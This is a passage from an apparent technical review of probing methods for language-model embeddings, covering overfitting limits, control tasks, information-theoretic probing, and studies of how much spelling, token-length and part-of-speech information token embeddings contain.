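A probe can score almost perfectly on its training tokens by any of these measures and still be useless on new ones. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many ways of labelling a set of points a flat boundary can separate. If the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on), a linear classifier in d dimensions can separate up to d + 1 of them however they are labelled. The classifier has d weights and one bias, and each training point adds one equation, w·x + b = 1 or −1. For points in general position, these equations always have a solution when there are no more equations than unknowns.

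A straight line can divide any three points in the plane in any way, as long as the points are not all on one line. It cannot separate the corners of a square by label if opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners don't. GPT-J's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, so the corresponding limit for a linear probe is 4,097 tokens. A probe trained on 1,000 tokens that contain a rare letter and 1,000 that don't should fit all 2,000 perfectly, even if the embeddings hold no information about spelling or the labels are shuffled at random. By MW and JB's counts, 15 of the 26 letters begin so few tokens that a balanced first-letter set would not exceed 4,097 tokens.

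By Cover's count, a linear classifier can separate exactly half of all labellings at twice the limit, which is 8,194 points for GPT-J, and the share falls quickly beyond that. But even a probe trained on all 46,893 tokens can fit arbitrary labels if one class is small enough, because most of the labellings Cover counts are roughly balanced, and very lopsided ones are easier to separate. Suppose GPT-J's embeddings, after subtraction of the mean, were random vectors of length 1. Adding up the 78 vectors for X would give a direction on which those 78 tokens score about 1 each. The other tokens would score about 0, with a standard deviation of √(78/4,096), or 0.14. The highest of those 46,815 scores would be about 0.6, and the lowest X score about 0.67. A threshold between them would classify the whole vocabulary correctly, even though the vectors are random.

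The L2 penalty limits this kind of fitting but does not rule it out. Only the score on held-out tokens counts as evidence, because a probe that has merely fitted its training tokens has learned nothing that applies to new ones. A researcher who tries several values of α and reports the best held-out score has in effect used the held-out tokens for training, so α needs to be chosen on a separate development set. Small held-out sets also give noisy scores. With a 20% split, the letter X has about 16 held-out tokens, so one more missed token lowers recall by six points. Averaging over several splits matters most for letters with so few tokens.

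### Random vectors, random labels and surface features

A held-out score should be compared with more than guessing, because a probe can beat guessing even on random vectors, which scored 70 in Kaushal and Mahowald's substring test. Training the same probe on random vectors, with the same labels and split, measures how much of the score comes from the way the researcher built the dataset. In Kaushal and Mahowald's tests for single letters, these controls gave F1 scores between 47 and 54 for eight sets of English embeddings. The embeddings of LXMERT, a model trained on images and text, scored 62.4, only 8.5 points above their control's 53.92. Control scores can also be much lower. For English letters in Multilingual BART, a model for many languages, random vectors scored only 39.13, so subtracting that figure from the real score would exaggerate what the embeddings contribute.

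Randomising the labels shows how much a probe can learn by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed this for probes on hidden states, where the same word appears many times with slightly different vectors. They used ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, and a newspaper corpus annotated with 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word, in proportion to how often the real tags occur, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. For example, if they drew the adverb tag for "dog", they labelled every "dog" an adverb. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with such labels, so a probe can learn them only by recognising individual words and memorising each one's tag.

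They defined selectivity as the real accuracy minus the control accuracy. The probes in the table ran on ELMo's first recurrent layer. The non-linear probe is a small neural network with one hidden layer.

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, weights restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
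| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The non-linear probe with 1,000 units learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking the probe to 10 units barely lowered its accuracy on the real tags and made it far less able to memorise random ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reliably help. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's lead in accuracy may come from word identity, which is easier to read there.

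A control that gives each token its own random label is uninformative on token embeddings. Hewitt and Liang point out that a control probe cannot score above chance on words it has never seen, and each token has only one vector, which is either in the training set or held out. The held-out control score is therefore at chance by construction, and selectivity is just the real score minus chance. The control becomes informative if the researcher draws one random label per word family, so that " dog", " Dog" and " dogs" share it. A held-out control score above chance then means that related forms of a word are on both sides of the split, which the lemma split is supposed to prevent.

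In 2026, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues probed snapshots of the open Pythia models from throughout training to follow when each kind of information appears, and they trained a control for every probe. For part of speech and the other classification tasks, they gave each word a random label drawn from the real label distribution. The training and test sets shared many words, so the control probe could score well by memorising them. In two syntactic tasks it beat the real probe at every snapshot, because word identity is easier to read from the hidden states than sentence structure. For numerical labels, such as a token's frequency, they kept the tokens or token sequences in the training and test sets entirely separate. The control's R² was then negative throughout, so selectivity, the probe's score minus the control's, was higher than the probe's own score. Reports of selectivity on held-out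 tokens should therefore include both the real score and the control score.

High selectivity can come from a spurious relation between the vectors and the labels, because random labels destroy every such relation, spurious or not. A place-name probe that has only learned to detect capital letters would have high selectivity, because capital letters don't help predict random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

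To catch this, a researcher can use the classifier that checks the matching as a baseline, since it sees only surface features, and measure how much the embeddings add to its score. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues probed a Pythia model for whether the next verb should be singular or plural. Always guessing the more common answer was right 66.9% of the time, a rule that looked only at the last word before the verb reached 84.7%, and the probe reached 93%. The probe beat the constant guess by 26 points, but its 8-point lead over the last-word rule is the relevant one for judging whether the model tracks the subject of the sentence. Kaushal and Mahowald ran a similar check for spelling by training a classifier on grammatical features instead of embeddings. It clearly beat the random control but could not account for everything their probe had found.

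Shuffling labels within groups shows how much of a probe's score could come from a feature the group members share. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a hidden state, taken from a model's step-by-step reasoning, will help the model reach the right answer. Earlier positions succeed more often, so position alone could produce a good score. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the effect of position and removes everything else. The real probes beat this control by an average AUC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. For token embeddings, the equivalent is to shuffle labels among tokens with the same capitalisation, length, leading space and frequency band. Those four features cannot explain the part of the probe's score that exceeds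 this control.

### Linear or more powerful probes

Hewitt and Liang's results favour simple probes, but they acknowledged that the simple probe missed some of what ELMo encodes about sentence structure. On the harder task of finding which word each word in a sentence depends on, non-linear probes scored 92% to 94%, while the simplest type they tried scored 89%.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes altogether. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, the number of bits that a representation R provides about a label T:

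I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The information that the representation R gives about the label T is H(T) − H(T | R), where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but any probe's average log loss on new data is an upper bound on it, so every probe gives a lower bound on the information. A better probe gives a tighter bound, and deliberately weakening the probe makes the estimate worse. On this view, there is no difference between the representation encoding the property and the probe learning the task.

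A model computes its hidden states from the sentence, so the states cannot contain more information about a word's part of speech than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues show that, under a mild assumption, the states contain exactly as much. They conclude that probing for information as such may not be well founded and that the field needs a formal definition of how easy information is to extract. They also compared BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, with word vectors that ignore context. BERT gave a higher estimate of part-of-speech information in only five of eleven languages.

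Token embeddings are the extreme case of this argument, since a lookup table can recover every token's first letter from its embedding without error. The mutual information between the embedding and the label "begins with S" is therefore the maximum possible, about 0.44 bits per token, and it would be the same for random vectors. Pimentel and colleagues are right about mutual information, but here it doesn't show how the model arranged its vocabulary, so a probe can only measure how easily the label can be extracted.

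*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how well embeddings predict labels by the fewest bits needed to send the labels to someone who has only the embeddings. For the S labels, a code that uses only the proportion of S tokens takes about 20,600 bits. A probe can shorten the message if the embeddings help to predict the labels, but the receiver does not have the probe, so the total must include the bits needed to convey it.

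Voita and Titov's online code trains the probe in stages. The sender transmits the labels of the first 0.1% of the data without any model. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to encode the next block, with −log₂ p bits for each label to which the probe gave probability p. A label predicted with probability 0.99 takes about 0.015 bits, and one predicted with probability 0.5 takes a full bit. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with blocks ending at 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100%. The total number of bits is small if the probe can learn the pattern from few examples. Voita and Titov also used a second method, which directly counts bits for the precision of the probe's weights, and the two methods agreed.

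They tested both on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's random tags. Layer 0, which represents each word without its context, is the nearest thing in ELMo to token embeddings. On that layer, a non-linear probe scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones, so by accuracy the layer encoded random tags better than grammar. This can happen because a random tag depends only on the word, while a real one also depends on the sentence. Description length was shorter for real tags, as expected. They took 163,000 bits against 267,000 for random tags when the code included the probe's weights, and 173,000 against 302,000 in the online version. Across ten probe designs on layer 0, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

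Control tasks have also drawn criticism. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the trained classifier with a trained prompt. This method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, that would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. If it did, the probe should learn random labels equally well from any representation. Hewitt and Liang's own results support the objection, since their linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags from ELMo's first layer and 65.2% from the second. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that much of the disagreement is about presentation. It treats randomising the labels and randomising the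 representations as equivalent controls, and recommends using either one rather than the probe's raw loss.

Testing a token-embedding probe on truly new words removes most of the concern about memorisation, because memorising the label for " dog" does not help with a word that was not in the training set. A better reason to use a linear probe than avoiding memorisation is that it gives a direction. A non-linear probe may score higher, but it has no single weight vector to compare with a token's embedding or subtract from it.

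It is still worth training a small non-linear probe on the same split to see whether the linear one misses something. A large gap between their scores would mean that the embeddings contain the property in a form that no single direction captures. *Refit the Probe* (2026) made this comparison on small models trained on artificial tasks such as tracking nested brackets. In one transformer layer that carried the information, the linear probe scored 0.961 and the non-linear one 0.969. In layers where the linear probe did poorly, the non-linear one was generally worse. MW and JB likewise found that their linear letter probes scored surprisingly close to Kaushal and Mahowald's non-linear ones, though the two pairs used different test sets.

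## Probing for spelling

A language model receives the token " dog" as an index number, which doesn't indicate that the word has three letters or starts with D. If a probe can use embeddings to predict the letters of tokens it wasn't trained on, the model must have learned about spelling indirectly, from training on ordinary text. Four studies found spelling information in embeddings, but their results differ on how much there is and whether a linear probe can read it.

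### Spelling out whole tokens

Itzhak and Levy's spelling probe, SpellingBee, is a small character-level language model. For "cats", it learns to give a high probability to "c" given the embedding, then to "a" given the embedding and "c", and so on.

SpellingBee spelled 31.8% of held-out tokens exactly from the embeddings of RoBERTa-Large, about the same as for GPT2-Medium, and 40.9% from those of an Arabic model, AraBERT-Large. With the filters for related words that halved GPT2-Medium's score, the scores fell to 17.7% for RoBERTa-Large and 19.5% for AraBERT-Large. The paper's claim that up to a third of RoBERTa's vocabulary can be spelled from its embeddings rests on the unfiltered test, so a fairer estimate is closer to a sixth.

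Exact spelling is a strict measure, since one wrong letter makes the whole answer wrong. The filtered probe spelled " Reed" as " Redd", " break" as " breach" and "Catholic" as "Cravital". Of the 20 misspellings in the paper's sample, 13 begin with the right character. A probe trained on random vectors spelled " Psychic" as " joacter", which is unrelated to the token but looks like English because the probe had learned general spelling patterns. On a softer measure that counts shared letter sequences, RoBERTa-Large scored 34.8 out of 100 with the lemma filter, and random vectors scored 7.0.

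SpellingBee's exact scores are low even for CharacterBERT, which computes each word's vector from its letters. After filtering, the probe recovered only 12.9% of CharacterBERT's whole words, compared with 9.9% for RoBERTa-Base, which does not receive letters as input. The probe does not fully explain the low scores, however, because a fresh probe spelled 93.5% of held-out tokens from embeddings that Itzhak and Levy had trained solely for spelling. Ordinary training evidently leaves spelling in a form that is much harder to extract.

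Short tokens were much easier to spell than long ones. Without a filter, SpellingBee spelled most tokens of two to four letters correctly, but once near neighbours were removed, it hardly ever spelled a token of six or more letters correctly.

### Which letters a token contains

Kaushal and Mahowald set an easier task. They trained 26 non-linear probes, one for each letter, to predict whether a token contains that letter anywhere. The first column of the table gives their main F1 scores. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) repeated the experiment on three of the models and reported accuracy, which is usually close to F1 when the classes are balanced.

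| Embeddings | F1, Kaushal and Mahowald | F1 on random vectors | Accuracy, Sato and Sasano | Accuracy with token length matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 93.70 | 48.36 | 88.0 | 84.0 |
| RoBERTa | 86.41 | 47.33 | | |
| GPT-2 | 84.25 | 52.31 | 79.4 | 75.5 |
| BERT (lowercase) | 77.48 | 49.37 | 69.1 | 67.1 |
| GloVe | 67.57 | 49.57 | | |

GloVe is a set of word vectors from 2014, computed from how often words occur near each other. All five sets of embeddings beat their controls by a wide margin, and GPT-J's did best in both studies.

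The headline scores are probably too high. Sato and Sasano compared them with the letter-by-letter chart in the 2022 paper and concluded that they apply only to the letter z. The paper's text supports this conclusion. It gives GPT-J scores between 83 and 86 for the vowels U, A, O and E, and MW and JB read the same chart as showing a range of about 83 to 94 for the whole alphabet. Even if those four vowels all scored 86 and the other 22 letters all scored 94, the average would be 92.8, below the headline 93.70. The 88.0 from the repeat study is a better estimate of GPT-J's average.

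The last column of the table also corrects for token length. Long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so a probe that detects only length can beat guessing. Sato and Sasano gave the positive and negative examples the same distribution of lengths, which lowered GPT-J's accuracy by four points and GPT-2's by almost as much. Length therefore accounted for some of the models' apparent knowledge of letters, but most of it remained.

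Rare letters were easiest to detect. In the 2022 study, J, W, X, Q and Z all scored above 93 for GPT-J, and vowels scored lowest. Short tokens were again easier than long ones. In a small model that Sato and Sasano trained themselves, accuracy fell steadily from 80.4% for tokens of up to three letters to 62.3% for tokens of seven or more. The evidence on frequency is mixed. SpellingBee did better on common tokens, while Kaushal and Mahowald found a slight, borderline advantage for uncommon ones. Common tokens tend to be short, and Itzhak and Levy could not separate the effects of length and frequency.

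Kaushal and Mahowald also probed the embeddings of Multilingual BART for letters in non-Latin scripts. Their probes reached F1 scores of 81.37 for Cyrillic, 78.61 for Devanagari and 76.37 for Arabic, compared with 80.95 for English, all without the lemma split.

### Linear probes on GPT-J

MW and JB's linear letter-presence probes nearly matched the 2022 scores overall and exceeded them on the four rarest letters, J, X, Q and Z. A non-linear network can represent everything a linear probe can, so it should normally score higher. MW and JB suspected that their probes had overfitted.

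Their results on vowels agree with the earlier study. Of the six shortest weight vectors among the letter-presence probes, five belong to vowels and the sixth to Q. Logistic regression lengthens its weight vector as the classes become easier to separate, so one would expect short vectors for common letters such as vowels if their presence were hard to detect. Q's vector is probably short because few tokens contain the letter, which leaves few positive examples for training.

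A token's first letter can be predicted by computing the cosine similarity between its embedding and the weight vectors of 26 first-letter probes, ignoring the biases, and choosing the letter with the highest value. This method gave the right letter for 46,275 of GPT-J's 46,893 alphabetic tokens, or 98.7%. GPT-J itself, when prompted with two example sentences that each named the letter a string begins with, gave the right letter for about 96.7% of a sample of more than 20,000 tokens. The two methods rarely failed on the same tokens.

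The first-letter probe vectors also respond to later letters in the token. When MW and JB ranked the 26 vectors by their similarity to a token, the vectors for its later letters often came near the top, behind the one for its first letter. A direction labelled "starts with P" is therefore partly a direction for containing P.

Prompts were much less successful on letter presence. When asked whether " peace" contains a given letter, such as G, GPT-J tended to answer yes whatever the letter, although it could often spell the word correctly. A probe can thus find information in the embeddings that the model does not express in a single step. MW and JB separately tested whether GPT-J uses the first-letter directions when it does answer correctly, by editing embeddings.

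### A linear classifier that failed

Hiraoka and Inui, by contrast, state in a footnote that they chose a non-linear probe because a linear classifier "was incapable of extracting character-level information from embeddings". They give no scores for the linear classifier. Their main probe was a network of three linear layers with a non-linear function between them.

On held-out tokens, the non-linear probe predicted the first letter correctly more than 80% of the time for LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy fell with each later letter position. The probe was far less accurate for the fourth model, Amber-6.7B, even on the first letter. All four models could still spell when prompted with three examples, getting the first letter right more than 94% of the time. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% of its tokens without error.

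Hiraoka and Inui infer that the later layers reconstruct most of the spelling. Probes on the hidden states support this inference, because accuracy on the later letters rose sharply partway through each network, at about 45% of the depth of LLaMA3-8B. Their heading "Embeddings do not Know Characters" goes further than the evidence, because the later layers can retrieve a token's spelling from its identity even when a probe cannot predict the spelling of unseen tokens.

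| Study | Embeddings | Probe | Task | Tokens scored | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itzhak and Levy | RoBERTa, GPT-2, AraBERT | small character-level language model | spell the token | held out | 17.7% exact for RoBERTa-Large, with related words removed |
| Kaushal and Mahowald | GPT-J and seven others | non-linear | is the letter present? | held out, split by lemma | F1 of 83 to 94 for GPT-J, depending on the letter |
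| MW and JB | GPT-J | linear | is it present? is it first? | all tokens, including those used in training | 98.7% on first letters |
| Hiraoka and Inui | LLaMA3, Gemma, Qwen2.5, Amber | non-linear | which letter is at position N? | held out at random | over 80% on first letters in three models |

The most obvious difference is that MW and JB scored tokens that their probes had trained on. Overfitting could explain the good results on rare letters, because a linear probe can separate the 78 X tokens from the rest even if the embeddings are random vectors. It cannot explain the S direction, because the 2,132 tokens that rank highest for S all begin with S, whereas a linear regression on random labels for a class that large would reach an AUC of only about 0.78 on its own training tokens. It is unknown how far the 98.7% would fall on unseen word families.

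The tasks also differ, because a probe can detect whether a token contains an R without information about where the R is. In Kaushal and Mahowald's experiment, recall was 95.2% for letters in first position and 94.5% for letters in second position, and it fell by only about one point per position after that. The steep decline that Hiraoka and Inui saw is compatible with this if embeddings carry much more information about which letters a token contains than about their order. The different models could also contribute to the difference, so the comparison is only suggestive.

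Token length shifts the results in the same direction. Hiraoka and Inui used only lowercase tokens of five or more letters, which are the hardest to probe in every study that measured length. GPT-J's alphabetic vocabulary includes many shorter tokens, as well as capitalised and uncapitalised versions of the same word.

None of this explains why a linear classifier would fail completely on first letters when the non-linear probe passed 80%, but the training procedure might. GPT-J's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions and typically lie at a distance of about 1 from their mean, so a single coordinate varies by only about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. A linear probe needs large weights to turn such small differences into confident predictions, and the first-letter vectors of MW and JB all have lengths above 80. If the other models' embeddings are similarly compact, a classifier that starts with small weights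 and takes small steps could stop training long before it reaches a good solution. A network with several layers can amplify its input more easily. Rescaling each coordinate to the same variance before training would test this explanation.

### Held-out linear probes in newer models

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) come closest to settling the question in *Character Information in Language Models*. They trained linear probes on 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, including members of the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 families. They rescaled the coordinates before training and tested the probes on words not used in training. They placed each word in a neutral sentence, such as one stating that it contains the word "cat", and probed the word's hidden states at 12 depths. The shallowest, layer 0, is the token embedding itself.

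They compared the probes' scores with a baseline they call the nuisance floor, which is the best score among several predictors that see only a word's length or its unordered set of letters. Knowing that a word is made up of a, c and t narrows its first letter to three candidates, so a probe has to find information about letter order to beat this baseline by much.

In all 16 models, the probes beat the floor for a word's first, last and most frequent letter. For the last letter, the average lead was 31.4 percentage points, and 73% of it, or about 23 points, was already present in the embedding. The embedding's share was 82% for the most frequent letter and a little over half for the first. The information did not increase reliably with model size, which casts some doubt on the common idea in earlier studies that larger models encode more spelling in their embeddings. GPT-J and GPT-2 differ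 in training text as well as in size.

These results contradict the footnote as a general statement, because linear probes did extract letters of unseen words from the embeddings of close relatives of the models that Hiraoka and Inui studied. The probes were trained on only two thirds of the 405 to 757 distinct words in each task, whereas Hiraoka and Inui had about 17,750 training tokens for LLaMA3-8B. A probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred training examples will usually perform well below what the embeddings would allow.

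Overlap between the training and test data may inflate the probes' accuracy on the last letter. The tokenizer splits some words into several tokens, and for the last letter the probe uses only the final one. Two different words that end in the token "ing" therefore have the same vector at layer 0, and if one is in the training data and the other in the test data, the probe is tested on a vector and label it was trained on. The effect may be small, because the words came from a list of 6,000 common ones, most of which are probably single tokens. Splitting the data by final token, or by lemma, would remove it.

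Probing multi-token words can also understate how much spelling information embeddings contain. *SubTokenTest* (2026) trained linear probes on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to count the letters in a string from the representation of its last token. The F1 score was low at the embedding layer and rose sharply within the first two or three layers. The last token's embedding contains nothing about the preceding tokens, and attention adds that information only in later layers, so the low initial score is not evidence about what single-token embeddings encode.

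The experiments make it likely that a linear probe can read a token's first letter and, to a lesser extent, which other letters it contains. The accuracy for GPT-J is still uncertain. Rerunning the 26 first-letter probes on GPT-J with whole word families held out would test it directly and take very little computing time.

### How letters get into the vectors

Kaushal and Mahowald argue that alphabetical lists cannot be the main source of a model's spelling knowledge, even though these lists group words by first letter. If they were the main source, a probe should detect first letters far better than second letters, but the difference in recall was less than one point.

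Their preferred explanations are links between letters and grammar and the many ways a tokenizer can split related words. Many adverbs end in y and most plural nouns end in s, so a vector that reflects a word's grammar also gives a clue to its spelling. GPT-J's probe for Y was most confident on the tokens "lly", " selectively", " subtly" and " mechanically". Sound can also be linked to meaning, as in the many English words for movement that begin with fl, such as "flap" and "flutter".

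To measure how much grammar contributes, Kaushal and Mahowald gave the same kind of probe grammatical labels instead of embeddings. With part-of-speech and name categories from spaCy, the average F1 was 52.34, slightly above the random control's 49.68. With labels from their own tagger, built on GPT-J's embeddings, it was 61.24. As expected, the scores were highest for S (66.82) and Y (64.89), while Q scored only 53.54.

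The score of 61.24 probably overstates grammar's contribution. The custom tagger takes a GPT-J embedding and outputs a probability for every category, and those probabilities can carry information from the embedding that is unrelated to grammar. The spaCy labels understate the contribution because of the word fragments. Grammar accounts for somewhere between three and twelve points above the control, and the full embeddings score far higher.

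The second explanation is that knowing how words are spelled helps a model handle inconsistent tokenisation. GPT-J's tokenizer keeps " dictionary" whole but splits the same word without its leading space into "d" and "ictionary", and the misspelling "dicionary" into "d", "icion" and "ary". Kaushal and Mahowald estimate from a sample of GPT-J's training text that a long word like "dictionary", with its inflected forms and misspellings, occurs in more than 200 different tokenisations. A model predicts text better if it treats all of them as versions of one word. It could memorise each correspondence separately, but representing the letters would cover all of them, including new ones.

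They tested this with CBOW, a version of word2vec that learns vectors by predicting a word from its neighbours. They trained six sets of vectors on the same 1.1 billion characters of text and varied only the tokenisation. For four of the sets, they split some of the words at random into other valid tokens, so that "schematics" might become "schema" and "tics" instead of the standard tokenizer's "sche", "mat" and "ics".

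| Tokenisation | F1 for letter presence |
|---|---|
| Whole words | 60.55 |
| GPT-J's tokenizer | 63.23 |
| The same, with 5% of words split at random | 66.00 |
| 10% | 65.64 |
| 20% | 64.23 |
| 50% | 62.33 |

The random controls all scored about 47. Across whole words and split words, the highest F1 was 5.45 points above the lowest. About half of that difference came from using word fragments at all, and half from the extra variation in splitting. Variation beyond 10% lowered the score, probably because the small training text then contained too few examples of each token. The gains are modest, and the experiment used simple word vectors, so applying its results to large language models is an extrapolation. Even whole-word vectors scored 13 points above their control, which varied splitting cannot explain.

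Sato and Sasano separated the causes more cleanly by altering the training text. They trained small GPT-style models on three versions of the same web text, the first of which was unaltered. In the second, they replaced each vocabulary item with its own random string, so that "she" became "wij" every time. The sentences kept their structure, but words with related meanings no longer shared letters. In the third, they replaced every letter at random each time it occurred, which removed all regularities of language. They tokenised each version both into word fragments and into whole words.

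| Training text | Word fragments | Whole words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Each item replaced by a fixed random string | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Every letter replaced at random | 58.2% | 50.0% |

When tokens are whole words, the model can learn about letters only through the links between a word's form and its use. The probe reached 61.2% on the original text and fell to chance when those links were broken. This is the clearest evidence for the first explanation, and it covers meaning as well as grammar.

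The 58.2% in the bottom row is more surprising, because that text contained only random letters. The information must have come from the tokenizer. Byte-pair encoding, which GPT models use, builds tokens by merging pairs of characters in a fixed order of priority. Suppose it has to split " abcd". If the merge of b and c comes before the merge of c and d, the result is " a" followed by "bcd". If c and d come first, the result is " ab" followed by "cd". Merge order therefore determines which letters can meet at a token boundary, so a model that learns which tokens follow each other learns something about the letters at their edges.

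Sato and Sasano confirmed this with an artificial tokenizer whose vocabulary was every lowercase string of one to three letters, with and without a leading space. A probe on a model trained on random letters still reached 62.4% accuracy. When they replaced each token with a random one of the same length, which destroyed the traces of the merges, accuracy dropped to 50.1%. They name another source in real text, the spelling rules that limit which letters can follow each other across a token boundary inside a word.

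The contributions do not add up. Fixed random strings gave 53.8% with word fragments, less than fully random letters did, although the tokenizer leaves traces in both. The models were small, and their 66.7% on ordinary text is far below GPT-J's 84.0% on the same length-matched test. The experiments show ways a model can learn spelling, but not how much each contributes in a large model.

Giving a model spelling information before training seems to make little difference to how well it learns to predict missing words. Itzhak and Levy trained two RoBERTa-Large models from scratch, one starting with embeddings that already encoded spelling and the other with random embeddings. After the first 1,000 training steps, their losses on new text never differed by more than 0.01. Either the model learns the useful part of spelling very quickly, or the task requires little of it.

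### The token-length direction

The number of characters in a token is a simpler property than its spelling. *Mech Interp Puzzle 2*, an exercise set by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, uses a regression on token length that leaves out extreme cases such as a token made of 512 spaces. Nanda presents the resulting direction as a numerical feature, meaning that adding the same vector takes a three-letter token to a four-letter one and a four-letter token to a five-letter one.

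A linear regression can predict token length well even if length does not lie along a single direction. In an invented example, tokens of three, four and five letters form clusters centred on (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The weight vector (3, 4, 5) returns exactly 3, 4 and 5 for these centres, so a linear regression would fit them perfectly. But the step from three letters to four is (−1, 1, 0) and the step from four to five is (0, −1, 1), and the cosine between these steps is −0.5. If length lay along a single direction, the cosine would be 1. Comparing the steps between the average embeddings of successive lengths would show whether this holds for real tokens.

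A single direction for token length is plausible because the model could then add lengths by adding vectors. If the probe's score w·x + b gives the length of one token, then w·(x₁ + x₂) + 2b gives the combined length of two. Attention adds weighted vectors from several positions, so later layers could read the length of a line of text from one sum. One reader of the exercise pointed out that if each length had its own cluster, the model would need something like a table of sums, with an entry for every pair of lengths. Readers suggested uses for a running total, including code with a maximum line length, plain-text tables and pictures drawn with characters.

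Hiraoka and Okazaki (2024), in *Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models on Surface Information of Tokens*, predicted token length from embeddings with a non-linear network, and Sato and Sasano cite their results as evidence that language models represent length. The four points that the letter probe lost on GPT-J's embeddings when token length was matched also suggest this, since the probe could benefit from length only if the embeddings encoded it.

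Acharya and colleagues, however, found no length signal above their baseline. A linear probe on the word's last token beat the baseline by only 0.3 points, and a probe on the average of all the word's tokens fell 4.8 points short. The baseline predicted length from the word's set of letters, which already reveals a good deal about length, because a word with seven different letters has at least seven characters. A probe could therefore fail to beat it even if the embeddings encode length. The probe also had only a few hundred training words, and the last token of a split word does not indicate the length of the whole word. When the prompt gave three examples and asked for the word's length, a probe at the position of the answer beat the same baseline by 38.3 points, so the models compute a word's length when the task requires it.

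Word frequency is another confound, because the shortest English words, such as "the" and "of", are mostly very common. Fitting the regression on tokens of similar frequency would show how much of the direction reflects length alone.

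## Probing for part of speech and topic

Whether a token is a verb or names an animal depends on how people use it, unlike its spelling, which its string determines. A model sees that usage throughout its training text, but researchers still report lower probe scores for grammar than for first letters, partly because many words change their part of speech from one sentence to the next.

### What the most common tag gives

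A researcher can score a part-of-speech probe on running text, where every occurrence of a word counts, or on the vocabulary, where each token counts once. On running text, a rule that always gives a word its most frequent tag is hard to beat. Textbooks usually put its accuracy on English newspaper text at about 92%. The rule works well because words such as "the" and "of" almost always have the same tag, and most other words have one tag much more often than any other.

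This rule is also the best a probe on token embeddings can do on running text, because the probe must give a token the same label every time it occurs.

In ELMo, sentence context adds roughly three to four points to part-of-speech accuracy. Voita and Titov's non-linear probe scored 93.7% on the layer that represents each word without its sentence, and Hewitt and Liang's scored 97.3% on the first layer that uses the sentence.

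A score of 90% on running text is weak evidence that a model arranges its vocabulary by grammar, because a probe could memorise one tag for each frequent word. Memorisation doesn't help on tokens held out of training, so the baseline there drops to the accuracy of always guessing the largest class.

### A tagger on GPT-J's embeddings

Kaushal and Mahowald's GPT-J tagger, which supplied grammatical labels for the spelling experiments, was a non-linear network that took one token embedding at a time as input. They trained it on about 220,000 tokens, with 45 part-of-speech tags, from CoNLL 2003, a collection of news text in which every word is labelled with its part of speech and whether it belongs to a name. The table compares the tagger with two based on BERT, one that uses the whole sentence and one that, judging by its name, uses single tokens.

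| Tagger | Part of speech, weighted F1 | Part of speech, macro F1 | Names, weighted F1 | Names, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J embeddings | 60.15 | 69.14 | 82.71 | 57.34 |
| BERT, token | 77.24 | 56.74 | 81.57 | 54.88 |
| BERT, sentence | 93.42 | 87.40 | 96.02 | 86.92 |

Weighted F1 weights each tag's score by how often the tag occurs, while macro F1 counts every tag equally. The GPT-J tagger's macro F1 for part of speech is higher than its weighted F1, so it did worse on common tags than on rare ones. One likely reason is that some tags cover very few strings. The word "to", for example, has its own tag, and a tagger needs to recognise only one or two vectors to get it right, while nouns and proper names are large, varied classes.

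A weighted F1 of 60 is too far below 92% to be the limit of what GPT-J's embeddings contain. Word fragments probably explain part of the shortfall. News text is full of names that the tokenizer splits, and a fragment such as "ary" can end a noun or an adjective. The training procedure may explain more of it, since GPT-J's coordinates vary so little that a network taking small steps can stop well short of a good solution. Kaushal and Mahowald give no random-vector control for the tagger, and news articles from one source share much of their vocabulary, so the score mixes grammatical information in the embeddings with what the network memorised about individual tokens.

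### Linear probes on held-out tokens

In *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages*, Budnikov and Yamshchikov (2025) fitted linear probes to the token embeddings of TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters and 256 coordinates per embedding, trained on simple children's stories. They tagged the tokens by part of speech with the text-processing library NLTK and kept the eleven tags with at least 200 occurrences. For each tag they trained a logistic regression on 80% of the embeddings and measured its ROC-AUC on the other 20%.

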